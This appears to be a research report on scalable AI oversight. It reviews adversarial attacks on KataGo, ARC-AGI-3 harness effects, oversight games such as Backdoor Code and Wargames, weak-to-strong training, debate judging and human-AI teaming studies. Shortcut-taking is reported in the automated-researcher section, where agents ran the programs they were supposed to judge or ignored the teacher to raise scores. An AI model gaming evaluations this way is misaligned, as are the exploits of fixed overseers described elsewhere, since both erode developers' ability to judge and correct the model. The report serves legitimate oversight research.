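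The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying problem. In 2024 Tom Tseng, who had worked on the original attack, and several colleagues tested three defences: training on positions people had constructed to illustrate the weakness, many rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it.

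The attackers in Go had the advantage of playing KataGo over and over while it stayed the same. An agent has a similar advantage when it can submit answer after answer to a fixed reward model. A developer has some defences that KataGo lacked, such as changing the overseer during training or giving the agent fewer attempts. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

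Go is usually counted as a single task, with one set of rules and a clear winner. The weakness appeared in a kind of position that ordinary games rarely reach. An overseer that is better than an agent "at coding" or "at contract law" could have hidden weaknesses of the same sort.

### Unfamiliar games for language models

Language models are far broader than Gato, and they can attempt games they have never practised. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists games that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten, including Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire. The model had also solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people are supposed to find easy.

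*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 environments, each a small game with several levels on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player has to work everything out by trying actions and watching what happens. The foundation published 25 environments as a demonstration and kept the other 110 for testing.

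The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the environments. Ten people tried each environment, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on first contact. Many environments had six or more successful players, but an individual could still fail a large number of environments. The 100% figure therefore applies to a group in which each environment is solved by at least one member, and it doesn't show that a typical person could solve them all.

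The scoring is also stricter than a simple count of solved levels. For each level, it compares the number of actions h that a reference person took with the number a that the AI took:

level score = (h/a)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1%. An AI that solves the level in twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Later levels count more, and a small bonus for beating the reference person cannot make up for unfinished levels. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

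The choice of reference person matters too. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation first used the second-best of the ten players. With that reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, at the launch in March 2026. In April the foundation changed the reference to a player near the middle of those who had completed the level, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with 0.50%.

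The reference person is roughly a middling successful player, so people who finish every level can still score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. The two figures may refer to different things, since a person who needs 1.4 times as many actions as the reference person on every level would finish the game but score about 51%. OpenAI also benefits from a low human figure, because it makes its models look closer to people.

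The best scores of AI models rose quickly after March. Alberto reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Within six months, human overseers no longer had a large lead at exploring unfamiliar situations, at least ones like these games.

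### How much depends on the harness

A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble with ARC-AGI-3 partly because the standard harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

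OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises old material to save space. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores about 10 points higher.

ARC Prize later tested Astra with both kinds of harness. The table shows the results at each reasoning setting.

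| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps Astra a great deal with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the harness that preserves its internal state. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. The lower scores therefore reflect how much Astra could carry over from one action to the next more than how well it could work out the rules. The best run with the second harness cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

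Comparing models fairly requires using the same harness. Many news stories set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness as Sol. The gap between the two models is still very large.

A harness can also supply skill that the model lacks. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with a few of the public games in mind. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that the model could read the screen and use the controls, and that its success in the first case depended on a strategy people had designed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings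 that are available to every user and were not developed for it.

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or only that it could not use the skill under the test conditions. When comparing an agent with its overseer, a developer should therefore judge the agent's skill by the best harness it could plausibly get, because a weakness that disappears when someone changes a setting offers little protection. The overseer's skill should be judged by what it achieves with the software it will actually use. Testing both on the same basic harness is fair to the models, but it can overstate the overseer's lead if the agent later works with better tools.

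### Whether success in new games carries over

*ARC-AGI-3* argued in its April version that AI models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers. On this view, their skills are uneven because of what developers chose to train. Astra's success could mean that it can now reason about unfamiliar situations, or that developers have trained their models on similar games.

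Both explanations may be partly true. ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning, and the model translated some puzzles into algebra that no earlier model had used. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested whether the gain carried over to Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of this genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

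That last result is also a small counterexample to dominance between successive models from one developer, and Astra provides a broader one. TNW reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in which Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at long office tasks and roughly 80 points lower on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. An 80-point deficit means losing about 61% of comparisons. Astra also did worse at customer support for banking, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. Some of these drops may be noise, since OpenAI says that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. But Astra was not clearly better than its predecessor at everything else, even though it scored eight times as high at exploring unfamiliar games.

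## Experiments with AI overseers

The game players ranked in the previous section all do the same thing, whereas an overseer judges what its agent produces. Having more general ability than the agent helps an overseer only to the extent that it makes the overseer better at judging, and a more capable agent may produce work that is harder to judge. When the overseer is also a model, researchers can easily run many trials with stronger and weaker overseers to measure both effects.

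### From general skill to skill at oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an agent. They use two kinds of Elo rating. A model's general Elo is its rating on the Arena leaderboard, and its domain Elo is based on its wins and losses in one game. Each model has two domain ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the agent.

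Engels and colleagues expect domain Elo to depend on general Elo in three stages. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model cannot play the game, and getting a little smarter makes no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, its rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂ it has mastered the game and has nothing left to gain, like a perfect player of tic-tac-toe. If E₁ and E₂ are the lowest and highest domain ratings, the curve is:

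- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

The four parameters g₁, g₂, E₁ and E₂ determine the slope, α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁), which is the number of domain Elo points gained per point of general Elo. Suppose an overseer wins half its games against an agent, and a developer replaces the overseer with one whose general Elo is 200 points higher. By the Elo formula, the new overseer will win 76% of its games if α is 1 and 57% if α is 0.25. If both overseers are on the same plateau, the new one will also win half.

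If every model lay exactly on such a curve, a generally stronger overseer would do at least as well as a weaker one at every game. It could still lose to an agent with less general ability, because the agent's rating lies on a different curve.

Engels and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The researchers asked language models to write programs for the game, then had the programs play one another. The ratings showed all three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models. In games where the data showed no plateau, the researchers fitted a simpler curve.

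### Debate and three other games

In this version of debate, one model argues both sides of a question over three rounds, and then the overseer, acting as judge, picks an answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, the judge's rating rose with its general Elo, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The debaters' rating probably stayed flat because a stronger model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one.

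Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points over the debaters. If α is 0.5 for judges, a judge with 200 more points of general Elo has a lead of 247 and is right 81% of the time. Replacing the debaters with a model 200 points stronger would not change the judge's accuracy, because the debaters' curve is flat.

Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth set, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat, so general ability hardly helped the judge. Each set had only 20 questions. The other three games had different slopes again.

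| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general Elo rises | Agent's rating as general Elo rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Rises more steeply than the agent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change to a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
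| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code, general ability helps the agent much more than the overseer, which makes the game look the worst for oversight. Stronger agents did better only because their altered programs worked more often, and among the programs that worked, theirs were no harder to detect. Wargames has slopes that favour the overseer but the lowest success rate for oversight, presumably because the game favours the agent at the ability levels in question.

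The last column estimates how often oversight succeeds when the agent is 400 points above the first overseer in general Elo, with whatever number of intermediate overseers works best. For three of the games, the rates are not much better than the 9.1% chance that a player 400 points behind has of winning an ordinary match. The rate for debate is far higher, but a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time.

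These rates also come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The 14 models in the study span only 274 points of general Elo, from 1,103 to 1,377, and Engels and colleagues assume that the lines will not plateau. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The slopes are better evidence than the success rates, and they differ so much between games that an overseer's general lead alone cannot predict how well it will oversee.

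### When intermediate overseers help

In a chain of intermediate overseers, each model oversees the next, stronger one after an overseer has checked it. Christiano's ALBA has the same structure, except that he wanted each overseer to be more capable than the agent it trains. Engels and colleagues calculate what happens when each overseer is somewhat less capable than the model it oversees.

Let G be the final agent's lead over the first overseer in general Elo, and D its lead in the ratings for the game. If both roles have a slope of 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

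[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

Adding steps makes each one easier, because it shrinks the gap G/n, but every step has to succeed. With a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three if the game favours overseers so much that the final agent has no lead in it (D = 0). If the game favours neither side (D = 400), oversight across the same gap succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two.

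So a chain of weaker overseers helps only if the task itself gives the overseer an advantage. The formula also treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, a flaw that the first overseer misses could make the second less reliable, so errors could build up.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

An overseer can also influence an agent through training, and it may not need to catch every mistake to do so. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels. The stronger model may already be able to do the task because of its earlier training, so the labels might only have to indicate which task to do.

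Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They measured the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the stronger model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

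The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Weak supervision therefore worked worst on the task that reward models perform, which is the most similar of the three to an overseer's job.

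How well the remedies worked also depended on the task. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A chain of intermediate models helped with chess, where large gaps between teacher and student had been the problem, but it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all with predicting preferences.

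A student with unlimited data would learn to imitate its teacher exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero. The students in these experiments copied some mistakes, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. In some cases a student's accuracy rose at first and then fell as training on the labels continued. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model's errors are hard for a large model to imitate. A person's errors may be easier to imitate, because the training text contains so much human writing. That text also includes good human answers to many of these tasks, and models would not have that help with work beyond human ability.

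In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weaker model writes criticism instead of labels. The experiments used a critic with 1.7 billion parameters to train a model with 4 billion on scientific reasoning, and a small Phi-4 model to help train one with 14 billion to follow instructions. These gaps are much smaller than the largest in the OpenAI experiments, whose models spanned seven orders of magnitude in training computation. Success with these critics does not show that a far weaker one would be useful.

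### Automated researchers and new tasks

In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer.

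Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so some of the improvement may come from choosing methods that happened to suit the test. Results outside that test are therefore better evidence of how well the methods work.

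Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods did on tasks for which the agents had not developed them.

| Method | Checking mathematics | Checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

Even the lower of the best method's two scores was about double what the human researchers had achieved on code. The second method relied on the student's own judgements before training, which Wen and colleagues explain were much weaker for code than for mathematics, so whether it worked depended on the student's skill profile. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. The larger model's initial preferences gave the method too little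 useful information, though the researchers had tried only one simple way of drawing those preferences out.

The agents also found shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had designed the task to be hard to exploit and understood weak-to-strong training well enough to write the baselines, but none of them had predicted these weaknesses in their scoring.

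A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had benchmarks. The agents' training methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on those benchmarks, usually within a working day. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had not worked with, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, bringing it close to the released model's alignment scores.

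This is better evidence of transfer than the first study provided, but it covers failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. It lists subtle failures as future work, and these give an overseer the most trouble because researchers can't build a benchmark for a failure they haven't noticed.

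### Weaker models as judges

A weak judge can lack either information or skill, and the difference affects how much help it can get from stronger models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both cases in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Four judge models answered two-choice questions, 128 from each of nine sets. Sometimes the judge answered alone. In debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

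Debate was most useful when the judge lacked information. On reading questions where only the debaters could see the article, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when it answered alone. But each did even better when it could read the article itself instead of relying on evidence the debaters selected.

When the judge and the debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, as on questions about mathematics, science and logic, debate made little difference. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with it, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Debate also made no significant difference on questions with images, but the only judge that could see images was Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, so that result isn't evidence about weaker judges.

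Stronger judges were generally more accurate on all kinds of task, which fits the strong general factor among models. Stronger debaters also made the judge slightly more accurate. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better arguments from the debaters.

They also let the stronger model pick the side it believed. It chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions and 84% of the questions that tested ability. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not, so training on these verdicts would reward the model for mistakes as well as correct answers. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

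*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeated the comparison with newer models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge, which can see both the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The main measure gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

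| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | None |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | None |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 16 points |

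Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained about as much from the critic as judges that could solve far more. The judge's skill at the task did not predict whether a critic would help. A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked less once they had a critic. In the cases that researchers reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. In the other three pairs, the judge ended up within 3 points of the critic's own accuracy, so the critic's ability determined the quality of the oversight. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these conditions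 from general differences in capability.

When a critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. For training, approving a wrong solution is the worse error because it rewards a mistake, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism changed hardly any verdicts.

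### Whether judging is easier than doing

Much of the hope for weaker overseers depends on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike (2023) argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this is true in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and customers can choose a smartphone they could not build. A programmer can confirm a bug more easily once someone points to the line and gives an input that triggers it.

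Leike accepts that there are exceptions, such as encrypting a message, which is easier than breaking the encryption. His programming example also leaves out the harder part of the overseer's job, knowing whether any bugs have gone unreported, as with Agent B's list of security flaws.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* directly compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge solutions. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems, but were right 76–91% of the time when they judged whether a solution was correct. Each model judged its own solutions, so if it had approved all of them, it would have been right about as often as it solved the problems. Scoring well above that level means it recognised many of its own wrong solutions.

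So judging was easier than doing in all five pairs, including the two in which the critic did not help. But an overseer that is better at judging than at doing can still miss an agent's mistakes if the agent's work is harder to judge than the overseer's own. The study cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models became better critics while their own work became harder to criticise. Which effect is larger may differ between tasks, as the slopes do in the four oversight games.

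Programming problems and puzzles also have answers that a computer can check, so researchers can score the judges. Nobody has shown the same advantage for research plans or legal strategies.

### An overseer with the agent's own gaps

The critics in that study mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and rarely invented flaws in correct ones. This is to be expected when a model checks its own work, because a misunderstanding that produced a wrong solution may also make that solution look right. A different model can have the same problem if it tends to make the same mistakes.

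*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this tendency with a score that depends on how far models' mistakes overlap and adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance. The adjustment is needed because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree 82% of the time. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

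An invented example shows how much this can weaken an overseer. An agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. Each overseer in the table answers the questions itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own.

| Overseer | Its own accuracy | Wrong answers it catches, out of 100 | Right answers it rejects, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the agent, and wrong only where the agent is also wrong | 92% | 20 | 0 |
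| Equally strong, with unrelated mistakes | 92% | 92 | 72 |
| Weaker than the agent, with unrelated mistakes | 85% | 85 | 135 |

The first overseer dominates the agent but still approves 80 of the agent's 100 mistakes. The third overseer is less accurate than the agent but catches more than four times as many mistakes as the first. It also rejects 135 correct answers, so a developer could not rely on its verdicts alone. It would be more useful for choosing which answers to check more closely.

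Training makes the first overseer's weakness worse. The agent can learn from it to correct 20 mistakes, but then the two give identical answers, so the overseer never objects again. The remaining 80 mistakes receive full reward and can't be detected from the overseer's verdicts. A higher rank helps only on questions that the overseer gets right and the agent gets wrong, and there may be few of those when the models are similar.

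*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also finds that much of the benefit of weak-to-strong training came from complementary knowledge, which the weaker teacher had and the stronger student lacked. This suggests that a specialised teacher can be more useful than its average score implies, provided it is strong in areas where the student is weak.

Similarity can also bias an overseer's verdicts directly. Models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In a possibly related result, Kenton and colleagues found that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that models prefer the output of their own family.

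In all five pairs in the table of critics and judges, both models came from the same developer, so the study doesn't show how much a judge from a different developer would have noticed. Using an overseer from another developer may not be enough, however, since several superhuman Go programs had the same exploitable weakness. Making the overseer very different from the agent can also make it harder for the overseer to learn what the agent knows. Christiano's approach to informed oversight might address this by having the overseer share the agent's weights, but such an overseer would probably share the agent's blind spots too.

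A developer can measure the overlap before relying on an overseer, at least where the right answers are known. The developer collects the agent's mistakes and counts how many the overseer catches, then counts how many of the agent's right answers it rejects. The first overseer in the example would beat the agent on any ordinary benchmark, but this test would show that it misses four in five of the agent's mistakes.

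## Experiments with human overseers

A model's skill profile is usually closer to another model's than to a person's, so a human overseer should catch some of the agent's mistakes that an AI overseer would also make. But the person also has to know when to overrule the agent. Experiments in which people work with help from a model give some idea of how often they get this right.

### Consultants with GPT-4

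*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. The researchers gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps. The rest studied a company's brands and recommended the one with the most potential for growth. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

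The researchers checked in advance that GPT-4 could do the shoe tasks well from simple instructions. They designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company staff contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
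| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 wrote better answers and worked about a quarter faster, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right on the brand case than consultants without it. The group that received the introduction to prompting did worst there, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

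The consultants were working in their own field, their results could affect their bonuses, and nobody required them to use GPT-4's answer. If they had recognised that the case was beyond the model's ability, they could have ignored its answer and also scored about 84%. They were better than the model at this task, yet many accepted its worse answer. They also spent less time on the case, which suggests they checked less.

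Someone reviewing the consultants' reports would have had trouble spotting the wrong recommendations too. The graders who scored the reports for coherence did not know the right recommendation, and they gave higher scores to consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong.

The researchers chose this single case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result does not show how often consultants run into such cases. Each consultant did only one of the two kinds of work, and nobody asked them to predict what GPT-4 could do, so their difficulty in telling the two kinds apart is inferred from their results. Newer models might solve this case, but the same thing could happen wherever a model has a weakness that its user does not know about.

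### When a person and a model do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper combined the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

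People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the accuracy of someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the AI, assuming the two make mistakes independently.

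| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, the person could have improved the AI's accuracy a lot. The bird identifiers achieved most of that gain, while the review readers lowered the AI's accuracy by 4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer. The earlier calculation for a team of specialists assumed that this decision would be made correctly. In more than 95% of the combinations studied, a person had to make it.

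By this pattern, the consultants should have done better on the brand case with GPT-4's help, since they were better at it than GPT-4 was. They may have done worse because GPT-4's answer was convincing and because GPT-4 was good at much of their other work.

The most important case for oversight is when the AI outperforms the human, and the average result in that case is discouraging. But these experiments mostly measured overall performance. An overseer who lowers overall performance could still be worth having when approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as in training.

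Results also varied widely around this average, and most of the experiments used AI systems simpler than today's models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when creating something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Oversight mostly involves choosing, since the overseer has to approve or reject.

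Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that such help can do harm. In the study, people checked facts in AI-written answers with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's was also more accurate than relying on either alone, so the person does not always have to decide whom to trust.

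### Non-experts between a model and an expert

Sandwiching experiments test oversight more directly. They use a model that is more capable than a non-expert at some task but less capable than an expert. The non-expert supervises the model with the method the researchers are testing, and the expert takes no part until the end. The researchers then measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision would achieve, as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains. Having an expert lets researchers score the overseer now, before models surpass everyone at the task.

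In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a model freely before answering difficult questions. In one task, participants answered questions about a story under a time limit. The instructions suggested asking the model for quotations from the story or for the best arguments for each answer. They also advised restarting the conversation several times, because the model tended not to contradict its earlier mistakes. People with the model's help answered more accurately than either people or the model alone.

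Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of this result, which had looked like evidence that non-experts can find a stronger model's mistakes by questioning it. Participants may have done well mainly by giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's answer otherwise. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

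That strategy can beat both the person and the model even if the person has no skill at oversight. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, and so gets 47.5% right. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30% they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair gets 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79% right. The person found no mistakes on questions whose answers they did not already know. If the model gets 95% right, the pair gets 96.5%, and the person's contribution shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1.5.

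Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would not work well. They asked 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four two-option questions, and the model, a version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of the four correctly. The participants knew that it was usually right but not always. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to it. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

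Each of these 192 people faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, they wrongly rejected more answers than they corrected.

Some of the catches were also luck, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model gave the right answer after giving the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. But in 40 of the 72, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Questioning a more knowledgeable model can therefore work, but these participants could not do it reliably.

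Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the researchers found no overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the internet. The search made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research gave no overall advantage.

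### People as judges of debates

Reading arguments for both answers is a very short form of debate. In a full debate, the two sides can also reply to each other, which should make weak arguments easier for a person to spot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text they had not fully read. In later experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that debate did better than consultancy, for both human and model judges.

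Carro and colleagues tested people who lacked expertise but had no text hidden from them. They recruited 507 people online and asked them to choose between a true and a false claim about a little-known scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, to see whether a debate could correct it.

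| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51% | 49% |
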